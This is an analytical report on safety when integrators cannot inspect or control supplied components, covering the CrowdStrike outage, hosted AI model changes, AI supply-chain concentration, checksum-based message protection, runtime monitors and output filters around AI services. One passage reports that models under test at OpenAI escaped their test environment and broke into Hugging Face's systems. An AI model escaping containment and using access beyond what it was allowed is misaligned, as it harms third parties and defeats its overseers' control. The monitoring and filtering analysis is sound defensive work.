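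The company that connects the components is in a better position than the others because it can record what passes between the components. It can then replay the employee's message without the database's additions and see whether the classifier still reports a crisis. It doesn't need anyone's source code for this, but the components must stay the same or their earlier versions must still be available.

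Cesarano and Monperrus describe a chatbot whose answers got worse over two weeks. During that time, its document search index, the filter on its answers and its system prompt all changed. The index changed because of an update to the embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a computer can search it by meaning. The chatbot produced no error messages, and its response times looked normal.

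Three changed parts, each in its old or new state, give 2³ = 8 combinations. A team that could run all eight would find out which change, or which pair of changes, made the chatbot's answers worse. If the embedding model belongs to another company that has withdrawn the old version, the team can run only the four combinations that use the new one. If the answers are poor in all four, the new embedding model is the most likely cause, but the team cannot restore the old one to check this or to repair the chatbot.

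### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that an IT system used by more than half of GP practices in Britain went down.

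Customers could delay some of CrowdStrike's updates, but not the faulty one. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. Customers could install a new version of the sensor at once or stay one or two versions behind. But they could not hold back Rapid Response Content, the frequent files describing new kinds of attack that CrowdStrike sent to the sensor straight from its cloud. A customer that always stayed a version behind could still receive the faulty file, because it affected every sensor version since 7.11, which had been released almost five months earlier.

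CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to an interface. Version 7.11 of the sensor could look for a new type of attack by comparing activity on the computer with a list of values. One file defined the list as having 21 values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This caused no trouble as long as the 21st entry was a wildcard, because a wildcard matches anything and the sensor didn't have to look up a value for it. The tests and the content that CrowdStrike sent out in March and April all used a wildcard there.

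The July content required a particular 21st value. CrowdStrike's checking program approved the content because the program was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike also had each new Windows release of the sensor certified through Microsoft's hardware certification programme, using the content files current at the time. The certification therefore covered the sensor with its early 2024 content, and could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote in July. CrowdStrike correctly describes the content as configuration data, not code, but customers whose procedures for approving new software covered only code were not protected from it.

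Reading the source code might not have helped customers prevent the crashes. CrowdStrike's engineers could read and change both sides of the interface, yet they missed the mismatch from February to July. The power to block the update would have been more useful, because a customer could then have tried the new file on a few spare computers and seen them crash, without knowing anything about the 21 values.

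CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not immediately restore computers that had already crashed. On 29 July, ten days later, CrowdStrike said the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of its level before the update. It also began releasing content in stages and let customers choose when and where to install it.

Divided control did not cause the mismatch, which arose inside one company, but it explains why a GP practice could neither test the file beforehand nor refuse it. The remedy also shows that a supplier can let customers refuse a file if it wants to. However, a customer that holds a file back for a week is less able during that week to detect the attacks the file describes.

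### When a hosted model changes or disappears

The faulty file was at least easy to notice. A changed AI model usually keeps producing fluent answers, though some of them may be worse. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent within three months. That is one narrow task, so the result doesn't show that the model had become worse in general. But an integrator may depend on one narrow task. If a product relies on the model to recognise dangerous doses and the model becomes worse at this, the product is less safe even if the model has improved on average.

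According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers of hosted AI services usually reserve the right to change or withdraw them at any time, and disclaim legal responsibility for the consequences of their use. Customers have little power to object, because a provider with thousands of customers can easily lose one, and the customer may have built its whole product around the service.

Safety rules normally have a carmaker approve a change before releasing it, as ISO/PAS 8800 does for modified AI systems. This works when the carmaker makes or installs the change. But if the car sends the driver's words to a hosted model, the model's developer can replace it without the carmaker releasing anything.

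Some developers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the developer retires it. The integrator can refuse newer versions only until then. Suppose a program decides which callers need an ambulance, and a health authority has approved it based on a trial with one version of a model. The developer gives 12 months' notice that it will retire that version, but repeating the trial with the new one takes 18 months. For the last six months of the new trial, the health service has to use a version that the authority has not approved or switch the program off.

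Switching the program off may not be safe. If the health service has cut staff because the program answers most calls, callers may wait longer for a person than they did before the program existed. The maker could test a second company's model in advance, but it would have to pay for two trials and keep both sets of results up to date.

### One fault in many products

A supplier's mistake does more damage when many products depend on that supplier. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) examined how far the AI industry relies on a few companies. They searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 developers of general-purpose models, then used a language model to extract every relationship mentioned, such as one company investing in another or supplying it with chips. The cleaned data covered November 2022 to October 2026 and contained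 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties between them.

The best-connected 10 percent of companies account for about 80 percent of the ties, and about 85 percent of those that involve AI models. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties overall. They also link groups of companies that are otherwise less connected to each other, so a failure at one of them could spread from one group to another.

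Another measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the companies' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here sᵢ is one company's share of all the ties. If n companies have equal shares, H is 1/n, so 1/H gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same concentration. For AI models, 1,204 companies are as concentrated as about 28 equal ones, and for computing hardware, 740 companies are as concentrated as about 18. Concentration fell during 2023 and has tended to rise since, even though the number of companies has grown.

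These figures count reported ties, not sales, computing power or the number of people affected. A contract that supplies a whole country's hospitals counts the same as a small pilot project, and a partnership that stays in the news can be counted again each month. Because the search began with 36 well-known developers, it found more about them than about others, which probably exaggerates their share. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias but suggest that measuring shares by revenue would show even higher concentration. The map is good evidence that many companies rely on the same few suppliers, but weaker evidence of exactly how much they rely on them.

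Sharing a supplier can make failures happen at the same time, even if it doesn't make them more frequent. Suppose 100 hospitals each have their own scheduling software, and each program fails on one random day a year. If all the hospitals shared one equally reliable program, there would still be 100 hospital-days of failure a year, but they would all fall on the same day, and no hospital could send its patients to another.

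A large supplier may also be more reliable than 100 small ones, and when it repairs a fault, every customer can benefit. CrowdStrike stopped sending out the bad file worldwide within 78 minutes. But until the supplier acts, all its customers have to wait.

Deliberate attacks can spread in the same way. Early in 2026, attackers published a tampered release of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI models, through the normal distribution channel. Cesarano and Monperrus report that the release stole passwords and keys from the computers that ran it. Companies that installed updates promptly, which is normally good practice, were more likely to be victims.

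Some shared components are hard to notice. Cobbe and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the same cloud company hosts the application, provides one of its AI services and runs the servers for another. The pharmacy might buy its model and its answer filter from different firms without knowing that both use the same underlying model. The filter would then lack the independence that makes a second safeguard useful.

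A faulty component can also affect a company that never chose it. According to press reports collected by Cen and colleagues, in July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and datasets. Only those running the test could have inspected the barrier around it or stopped the test before the break-in, while Hugging Face could only defend its own systems.

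### Inventories, fixed versions and audit rights

Experienced software buyers can address much of this by asking for an inventory of components, keeping each one at a specified version, and negotiating a contractual right to audit the supplier. Each measure restores some control, but of a different kind.

An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, helps with inspection by listing the packages in a product and their versions. When news of the tampered LiteLLM release came out, a company with a good inventory could search it for the name and find the affected products within minutes, rather than having to ask every team and supplier.

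For AI, the inventory also has to cover models and data. Cesarano and Monperrus note that existing proposals for AI inventories describe individual items but do not connect them, so nobody can follow a fault from one item to everything made with it. Their example is LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-caption pairs that developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in it and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. But no software linked the collection to those models, so nobody could list them all.

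Even a connected inventory would not show whether two items work together. An index for searching documents is valid only with the embedding model that produced it, and a prompt may rely on a model answering in a certain format. An integrator can record the dependencies it knows about, and a program could then refuse combinations that break them. Such a record is much like a component contract, and it too covers only the dependencies somebody has thought of.

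An integrator can refuse a supplier's changes by fixing the version it uses. Programmers routinely do this with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package so that the same set is installed each time. This works because the integrator can keep its own copies, or because a public registry keeps old versions available. With a hosted model, the integrator usually has no copy. It can write a version number in its file, but the model's developer decides whether that version still runs. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore call for negotiated contracts on versions, backed by cryptographic proof of which model is running.

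An integrator that stays on one version of a package also keeps that version's faults. If researchers discover a security hole in it, a medical device maker that needs three months to repeat its tests must either leave the hole open for that time or install a repaired version it has not fully tested. An integrator faces this choice even if it has every right it could want, so a veto over updates works well only when testing is fast.

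An audit right allows the integrator, or someone it trusts, to examine a supplier's records and methods. It could reveal that a labelling company has halved its checks, or that a supplier never tests an interface with unusual values. It would not necessarily have revealed CrowdStrike's mismatch, which CrowdStrike's own tests missed. An audit also describes the supplier on the day of the visit, and normally stops at the companies that signed the contract. To reach the supplier's suppliers, every contract along the chain has to pass the right on. (Legal duties to share information could help where contracts don't.)

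Whether a company gets such terms depends on its bargaining power. A carmaker that orders a million brake units can insist on an audit, a fixed version and a year's notice of changes. The pharmacy probably can't get any of these from the developer of a leading AI model. Cobbe and colleagues note that smaller customers usually receive a standard contract.

The fourth premise is therefore true of most products with a large software stack, but it threatens a safety requirement only if the integrator lacks a power it needs over a component the requirement depends on. For the movable seat, it would be enough for the carmaker to know the guarantees of the brake module, network and seat module, test all three, and stop anyone updating them without a new test. The carmaker can negotiate these terms with two or three suppliers without involving the other 150.

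The pharmacy could see and control more if it ran a model with published weights on its own servers. It could then keep the same version for as long as it liked, replay any conversation that went wrong, and test every change to the instructions before customers saw it. But it would have to maintain the servers, install security fixes, and perhaps accept a less capable model. It still could not tell from the weights whether the model would recommend a dangerous dose.

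## Safeguards built around components one does not control

An integrator that cannot inspect a component or veto changes to it can still check its output. If those checks were good enough, a carmaker would not need its suppliers' source code, and the pharmacy would not need to know how its chatbot's model works. Network engineers have relied on this idea for decades, though its original form is more modest than later uses suggest.

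### The end-to-end argument of 1984

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which functions a network should perform and which it should leave to the programs that use it. They claimed that some functions can be complete and correct only with the knowledge and help of the application at the end points, although an incomplete version inside the network may improve performance.

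The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may return wrong data, a program may miscopy a block, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would remove only the network's errors. So the copying program on B reads the finished file back from B's disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on all the data. It sends the checksum to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the program copies the file again.

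Comparing the copy with the original checks every step at once, including steps performed by other people's software. Saltzer and colleagues objected to the alternative, making each step reliable, because it would require every program involved to be correct, including some that the copying program's developer did not write.

A fault at MIT showed what can happen without such a check. The network verified packets on each hop between gateways, but not while a gateway was storing them. One gateway began swapping two bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers had assumed that the network was reliable and repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through that gateway. The owners of the damaged files had to correct them by hand from old listings.

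A reliable network still saves time, even though the check at the ends is what ensures a correct result. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete on 37 percent of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰), but a file of 1,000 packets does so only about once in 23,000 attempts. The network therefore has to be reliable enough to keep retries rare.

Saltzer and colleagues call the argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and warn designers to identify the ends carefully. An early computer network, the ARPANET, confirmed the delivery of every message, but this was little use to applications that needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message. Similarly, confirming that a car's brakes worked requires measuring its deceleration, because a receipt from the brake module shows only that the command arrived.

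A file-copying program can also compare the copy with the original on computer A and try again after an error. A car, however, has no correct list of the pedestrians in the street to check against, and it may have no time for a second attempt.

### Safety messages over an untrusted network

When factory engineers send emergency stop signals over ordinary networks, they treat the network as a black channel, a term from IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic systems. Phoenix Contact's *Black channel principle* describes this as a communication channel whose properties are unsecured or do not fit the application. The sender and receiver do all the safety checks, so engineers do not have to rely on error detection in the cables and switches between them.

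Cars use a similar method. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes common specifications for vehicle software, offers several versions, which it calls profiles. A typical one works like this:

1. The sender adds a Data ID, a number that identifies this particular message and that no other message in the car should share. If a message goes to the wrong component, or another message takes its place, the ID will not match.
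2. The sender adds a counter, which goes up by one with every message and returns to zero after reaching its maximum. The receiver can then recognise a lost or repeated message, or one that arrives out of order.
3. The sender calculates a checksum from the data, the ID and the counter, and attaches it. AUTOSAR uses a type called a cyclic redundancy check (CRC).
4. The receiver calculates the checksum again, compares the ID with the one it expects, and compares the counter with the previous value.
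5. If no new valid message arrives within a time limit, the receiver treats the connection as lost.

A checksum from the sender would have caught the fault at MIT, because the gateway swapped the bytes after the sender would have calculated it. AUTOSAR also requires a CRC different from the network's own, so an error is less likely to get past both.

The receiver still has to respond to a failed check, for example by stopping the seat motor. The integrator has to choose a suitable profile and show that it detects enough errors, given how often the hardware fails and whether messages pass through a gateway. This was harder in the early years. *On the Fault Detection Capabilities of AUTOSAR's End-to-End Communication Protection CRC's* (2011) criticized the specification for giving only limited insight into the share of faults that two of the first profiles would detect.

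The counter can also fail to detect a steady delay. Suppose the planner in the earlier braking example sends a regular stream of commands, and the new gateway holds each one for 0.15 seconds. The commands still reach the brakes at regular intervals and in the right order, so neither the counter nor the time limit reveals that every command is late. PROFIsafe, a protocol for factory equipment, addresses this by having the receiver send an acknowledgement, so the sender can detect when the round trip takes too long.

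### How many errors a checksum misses

A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion. If corruption turns a message into random data, the chance that the checksum still matches is

p = 1/2³² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

so the receiver misses about one corrupted message in 4.3 billion.

To judge whether this is enough, engineers need a limit. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. At SIL 3, a complete function, from sensor to motor, may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour. PROFIBUS's *PROFIsafe the solution* explains that communication may use up only 1 percent of this, which leaves 10⁻⁹, or one undetected error in a billion hours. Walter (2025) gives the same figure in a Siemens lecture. If r is the number of corrupted messages an hour, then

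r × 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≤ 10⁻⁹

r ≤ 4.3

The network is therefore allowed to corrupt about four messages an hour. For a brake module that reports the car's speed every 20 milliseconds, or 180,000 times an hour, that is one message in 42,000.

Real checksums do slightly worse than the random case. The OPC Foundation, which publishes communication standards for industrial equipment, evaluated one of the 32-bit CRCs that AUTOSAR uses, for every message length its standard allows. The CRC missed at most 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ of corrupted messages, which lowers the limit from 4.3 corrupted messages an hour to 2.5. At some other lengths, the fraction missed was several orders of magnitude higher, so an integrator cannot assume that the same checksum protects longer messages equally well.

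The receiver can estimate how often the network corrupts messages by counting failed checks, because nearly every corrupted message fails the check. The integrator therefore does not have to know the rate. According to the OPC Foundation's *9.4 PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link*, a receiver set for SIL 3 continues after an error only if the previous error was more than an hour earlier. Otherwise it switches to safe values until a person acknowledges the problem. This keeps the rate of undetected errors below 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour even if the supplier guarantees nothing about the network's quality.

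The reply to the fourth premise succeeds here because the integrator can enforce a numerical limit on a network that it cannot inspect or change. But the calculation covers only accidental corruption. A CRC contains no secret, so an attacker who alters a message can calculate a matching checksum. Protecting against that requires cryptography.

### Intact messages with false content

Suppose the camera fails to recognise a pedestrian and sends the message "no pedestrian" on time, with the right ID, the next counter value and a valid checksum. The receiver would accept it even if the checksum were 64 bits long, because the checks show only that the message is the one the camera sent.

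The safety requirement covers everything from a person in the street to the movement of the car, but the message protection covers only the path from the camera's output to the planner's input. An end-to-end check in Saltzer and colleagues' sense would have to compare what the car does with who is actually in front of it. A runtime monitor is meant to get closer to this by checking the component's behaviour as well as its messages.

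### Simplex: a complex controller and a simple backup

The Simplex design combines two controllers. One is complex and performs well, but engineers cannot fully verify it. The other performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A switching rule leaves the complex controller in charge only while the simple one could still take over in time to keep the product safe.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted area, called a geofence. A neural network may fly it, while a conventional navigation system checks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary.

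The switching rule has to leave room for the takeover. Suppose a drone flies towards the boundary at 15 metres per second, the backup needs 0.5 seconds to take control, and it can then brake at 3 metres per second squared. The drone needs

15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 3) = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres

But the neural network might accelerate during that half second. If the motors can accelerate the drone at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 7.75 metres before the backup takes over and reaches 16 metres per second. It then needs another 42.7 metres to stop, so the backup has to take over about 50 metres before the boundary. The engineers writing this rule need to know how strong the motors are and how accurately the drone's position is measured, but nothing about the network's training or weights, so the calculation still holds if the developer replaces the network with a new version.

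Engineers can limit speed in the same way, with a separate device that measures it and cuts the power to the motor. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing the product until a simple guard is possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own track does not need to recognise other traffic.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains how monitoring a learned component fits the existing standards. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, engineers can treat the component as unrelated to safety. The monitor then has to meet the safety level that the component would otherwise have needed.

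Relying on a simple safeguard instead of a complex component helps because simple software is easier to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testing alone cannot establish the failure rate expected of critical aircraft systems, about 10⁻⁹ an hour, because it would take around 115,000 years. With no other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n* hours without one. If engineers already have strong reasons to believe that a program has no dangerous faults, the same test can justify confidence in another 10*n* hours. They can have such reasons for a short program that compares a position with a boundary, but hardly for a network with millions of weights.

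The geofence guard depends on a satellite position and a map, which conventional software can process. A guard that prevents a car from hitting pedestrians must first detect them, which usually requires another learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish guards that engineers can fully justify from guards that themselves depend on AI.

### A monitor for pedestrian detection

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), a framework that monitors a learned component's output for consistency. The component was YOLOv4, a neural network that detected objects in camera images for a car driving in a simulator.

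The researchers started with the rule that while an object classified as a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, the network must detect it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of the images. They wrote the rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and software turned it into a small monitoring program. The program used less than 0.1 percent as much processor time as the network.

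The monitor was then tested in 100 ordinary driving scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. In the difficult ones, the network failed the safety requirement 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures.

In one scenario, a mailbox hid up to 40 percent of a pedestrian, and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images. In another, the car turned towards a low sun and the network stopped detecting a pedestrian for 12 images. The monitor raised an alarm because a person who had just been close to the car disappeared from the output without leaving the area.

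In both of the missed failures, the network classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose another rule, that the network must not classify a pedestrian as a statue. The simulator can apply this rule because it has a record of what each object is. A car on the road has no such record and relies on the network to identify objects, so it cannot apply the rule.

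The detection rate of 29 in 31 failures, or 93.5 percent, is less impressive than it looks. Yang and Wang logged a failure when the network's output broke the same requirement they had built into the monitor, so a high rate was likely. With only 31 failures, the 95 percent confidence interval is also wide, running from about 79 to 99 percent. They counted alarms rather than avoided collisions, and an alarm helps only if it leaves enough time to brake.

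The absence of false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios is also weak evidence, because Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent, or one in 28. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 scenarios without a false alarm. The experiment does show that an integrator can detect some failures of a learned component from its output alone, with few resources and without the developer's help.

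### When the monitor shares the component's weakness

A guard that compares the car's planned path with its list of nearby people will approve a path towards someone missing from the list. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this objection to the Safety Force Field, which tries to keep a car out of unsafe situations, and to REDriver, which checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law. Both use the main system's picture of the surroundings. FAME has a related weakness, because its pedestrian rule does not apply to a person the network never classified as a pedestrian.

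The carmaker could give the guard its own sensors, or run different software on the same ones. But a second learned component might also miss the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the two failure rates, because some situations are difficult for any system. They doubt, for example, that any training set would have included an accident in San Francisco in which another vehicle knocked a pedestrian beneath a Cruise self-driving car. The Cruise car then dragged the victim several yards.

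Morikawa and Matsubara require engineers to look for causes that could make the component and its monitor fail together, much as ISO 26262 requires before splitting a safety grade. With learned components, the cause may be in the training data. The two suppliers may have trained their networks on the same purchased images, or used the same labelling company, with instructions that left out road workers. The integrator therefore has to inspect both the component and the monitor to find out whether the monitor is independent, even though it chose to use a monitor to avoid inspecting the component.

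Ordinary automatic emergency braking is a simpler guard that avoids the problem because it reacts to any obstacle close ahead, without trying to recognise people. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and did not help in sideways collisions at intersections. They also present the opposite view, that a last-second guard does not need to cover every cause of an accident because it can only brake or swerve. Even so, it would have to choose correctly between the two, and swerving requires information about what is beside the car.

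### When stopping is dangerous

Simplex depends on a backup that is safe in every situation where it may take over. Such a backup is often easy to provide in a factory. PROFIsafe normally replaces missing values with zeros, which cut the power, and a person usually has to acknowledge the problem before the machine restarts. The protocol also allows for machines where slowing down is the safe response.

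A moving car cannot always stop safely, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. If the car brakes to a halt in the fast lane of a motorway, the driver behind may hit it. Pulling onto the hard shoulder would be better, but the backup would have to find the shoulder, check that it is empty and cross other lanes. These tasks need cameras and learned components, so the backup starts to resemble the complex controller it was meant to replace.

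Even a stationary car may do harm. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. A guard that only prevents collisions would not intervene in these cases.

Yang and Wang list two alternatives to a full stop. The product can switch to a different component that keeps it running, or continue with reduced performance, for example by driving more slowly and leaving a larger gap. Slowing down gives every component more time and makes a collision less severe. But it does not help a pedestrian whom no component has detected, unless the car slows down before anything appears to be wrong.

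### False alarms and disabled monitors

A more cautious monitor intervenes more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose emergency braking prevents one collision per million kilometres and brakes needlessly once per 10,000 kilometres, or 100 times for each collision prevented. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would experience a needless stop about every eight months and a useful one about every 67 years. Most such drivers would never see the monitor help, and some would turn it off if they could.

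Companies can be tempted to weaken a safeguard that interrupts operation. Uber feared false alarms, so it delayed emergency braking by a second in a car that was already running without Volvo's own emergency braking. In a factory, a loose cable might corrupt two messages an hour and repeatedly stop a production line. The manager should have the cable repaired, but could instead set the receiver to tolerate an error every six minutes. The line would keep running, but the limit on undetected errors would be ten times looser. The OPC Foundation allows that setting only up to SIL 2.

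Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear power stations reduce the problem with several layers. The ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it approaches the edge of its normal range, and a separate shutdown system acts only if both have failed. The limitation system is valuable because it can prevent expensive emergency shutdowns, even though the final guarantee of safety does not depend on it.

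One proposal for cars adds a second AI system that would watch for danger and respond early and gently, with a simple emergency brake as the last resort. If the second system works well, the emergency brake intervenes so rarely that people may accept its abruptness. But the safety guarantee can then be no stronger than the emergency brake's, which covers only some kinds of collision.

### Filters around an AI service

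An AI service can have an input filter, which examines the user's question before it reaches the model, and an output filter, which examines the answer before it reaches the user. A pharmacy that offers such a service can install both without the model developer's permission. If it runs them itself, it can keep them unchanged when the developer replaces the model.

A rule-based filter can reliably enforce any requirement that a program can check from the text or the requested action alone. It can block web links, reject an answer that names a product the pharmacy does not sell, or refer the customer to a pharmacist if the model has not replied within ten seconds. Such rules are most useful when the model acts through a narrow interface. For example, Yang and Wang suggest limiting the total risk from an AI trader's orders over any five minutes. They have not tested this, but a program can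 add up the orders without any information about why the model placed them.

A dangerous dose is harder to detect. The usual adult maximum for paracetamol is 4 grams a day. If the pharmacy blocked only answers containing a larger amount, it would miss "take two 500 mg tablets every four hours", which adds up to 6 grams a day although no number in the sentence exceeds the limit. A better filter could calculate the daily total, but it would still need a rule for "whenever the pain comes back", which has no fixed total.

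Other dangers depend on facts outside the text. The usual maximum dose may be too much for a customer with liver disease, and the filter cannot detect the disease if the customer doesn't mention it. The pharmacy could require the software to ask about age, weight, illnesses and other medicines before the model answers. The filter could then look up each combination of medicines in the database of drug interactions. But this check would depend on the customer's answers, and the filter could not look up an answer as vague as "my heart pills".

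The pharmacy could use a second AI model as the filter, because a learned filter can recognise many wordings that no rule anticipates. But it also makes mistakes. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and the filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous answers and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million answers, it would block 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 100 harmless answers for each dangerous one. If the pharmacy relaxed the filter until it blocked only 0.1 percent of harmless answers, the filter might catch just 90 percent of the dangerous ones, and ten would reach customers.

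These rates are less reliable than the checksum's. The checksum's one in 4.3 billion is calculated by assuming that errors are random, whereas a filter's 99 percent would be estimated from a sample of past answers. That sample, like the pharmacy's other tests, goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. Users can also reword a blocked question until an answer gets through, and a worried customer may do this without meaning any harm.

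The pharmacy would get a firmer guarantee by giving the model less to do. The model could choose from passages that a pharmacist has approved, and an ordinary program could display the chosen one word for word. No answer could then contain a dose that the pharmacist had not approved, whichever version of the model was running. The model might still choose the passage for the wrong medicine, or the adult dose for a child, so each passage would have to state clearly whom it is for.

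Blocking an answer serves the same purpose for the chatbot as stopping does for the car. During the day, the pharmacy can pass the question to staff. At night, a customer who has taken too many tablets may be asking what to do, and a message that the service cannot discuss doses could delay them in getting help. The program that blocks the answer should at least display the emergency number, which it can do without the model.

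## Building the whole stack in one company

An integrator can write its own software instead of building safeguards around other companies' software. Divided control would then result from a purchasing decision that the company could reverse. A carmaker that reversed it could set and enforce a safety requirement from the sensors to the brakes. Tesla and Rivian, two American makers of electric cars, built their software this way from the start. Ford and Volkswagen have tried to switch from suppliers' software to their own, with mixed results.

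### The case for owning the software

A carmaker that writes its own software can put it on far fewer computers. *Ford Admits Its Current EVs Aren't Software Defined* (Hurd, 2026) reports that Ford's discontinued electric pickup, the F-150 Lightning, has more than 70 modules from almost as many suppliers. *The $30,000 Ford Electric Truck Might Be the Affordable Rivian*, published by The Drive, reports that Rivian's first pickup had 17 main modules, its successor has seven, and Ford plans five for its next electric pickup, the Fathom. Seventy modules have 2,415 possible pairs (70 × 69/2), compared with ten for five modules. Most pairs never exchange a message, but engineers looking for harmful interactions still have to find out which ones do.

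Whenever Ford makes a major update to the Lightning's software, the modules' manufacturers also have to talk to each other. Hurd quotes a Ford engineer who calls the staff who coordinate this work "people putty". If one team writes the software on both sides of an interface, it can change both at once. In the earlier braking example, such a team could make the planner faster when it discovered the gateway's delay, without negotiating with a supplier.

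Owning the software also gives the carmaker more information. Sammy Omari, who runs driver assistance at Ford and its subsidiary Latitude AI, says that driver-assistance systems usually combine modules from several suppliers, and that the carmaker has very limited access to their data. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that the second generation of BlueCruise, Ford's system for hands-free driving on motorways, will instead run on hardware and software from Latitude AI. A carmaker with the recordings has a better chance of noticing if the cameras keep missing people in wheelchairs.

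Tesla's repair of the Model 3's brakes is a good example of a fast fix. Early cars took far too long to stop in Consumer Reports' tests because Tesla had calibrated the anti-lock brakes badly, and Tesla corrected this with a wireless update. InsideEVs' *Why Everyone Is Struggling To Create 'Software Defined Vehicles'* quotes Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, as saying that no other company could have done this for a braking system. But the article also raises the question of whether Tesla's engineers had tested the stopping distance before selling the car. The ability to update cars at any time may tempt a company to sell them before they are finished.

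The best-documented advantages are lower cost and weight. Hogan reports that Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said the wiring in Ford's electric Mustang Mach-E was 70 pounds heavier and 1.6 kilometres longer than the wiring in the Tesla his engineers took apart. Ford says the Fathom's driver-assistance system costs 30 percent less than the existing one, according to Jalopnik's *Even The Cheapest Ford Fathom Will Have The Hardware For Level 2*.

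### Ford's two projects

Ford planned a new electrical architecture, called FNV4, for both electric and petrol cars. An electrical architecture is the layout of the computers, wiring and networks that a car's software runs on. In May 2025, Ford announced that it would merge FNV4 with a project to develop its existing architecture, FNV3.

Doug Field, the executive in charge, explained the decision in *How Ford's Software Vision is Redefining the Road Ahead for Customers* (Field, 2025). Drivers were switching to electric cars more slowly than Ford had expected, and he wanted petrol and hybrid models to get the new features too. He also thought it was a bad strategy to maintain a new architecture in some cars and an old one in others, because engineers would have to develop the same features more than once.

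Abuelsamid gives a less flattering account. He told InsideEVs that FNV4 should already have been finished, and that its software wasn't ready for the large electric SUV that Ford cancelled in 2024. The two explanations are compatible, since a late project is easier to abandon when the market has changed. There was also a technical obstacle, because a petrol car's 12-volt battery may run down during a long update, while an electric car's large battery can keep its computers powered.

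Meanwhile, a separate Ford team designed an electric vehicle from scratch, without having to support the company's older models. Its work led to the Fathom, which Ford plans to start selling in 2027. AutoSpies' *Ford's Fathom Pickup Probably Wont Launch On Time* reports that Farley told Automotive News, "We haven't landed the plane on mass production." Ford has therefore taken its in-house approach furthest in a vehicle that has no safety record yet, while its other models continue with an architecture based on the old one.

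### Volkswagen and Cariad

Volkswagen tried to make the change across its whole group at once. Herbert Diess, then its chief executive, set up the software company that became Cariad. According to Industriemagazin's *Volkswagen zerlegt seinen Software-Traum* ("Volkswagen dismantles its software dream"), it was supposed to write one platform that would eventually run on up to 40 million vehicles, from the Volkswagen Golf to the Porsche Taycan.

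Conflicting demands from Audi, Porsche and the Volkswagen brand slowed the work, and the late software delayed new cars. In 2019, a Porsche executive said that the electric Macan would reach dealers in 2021. In 2021, the plan was to unveil the car in 2022, and by the end of 2022 the date had moved to 2024 (Autoblog, 2023). Software problems also delayed the Audi Q6 e-tron, which shares the Macan's underpinnings, by about two years (Raymunt, *German manufacturer Audi unveils its new EV model*, 2024).

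Some cars already on sale had problems too. InsideEVs blames Cariad for glitches in early versions of the electric ID.3, ID.4 and ID.5, including frozen systems and unresponsive touchscreens. The families that control Volkswagen removed Diess in 2022, mainly because of Cariad's failures, according to InsideEVs' *Volkswagen Group Fired Diess Because Of Software Unit Fiasco*.

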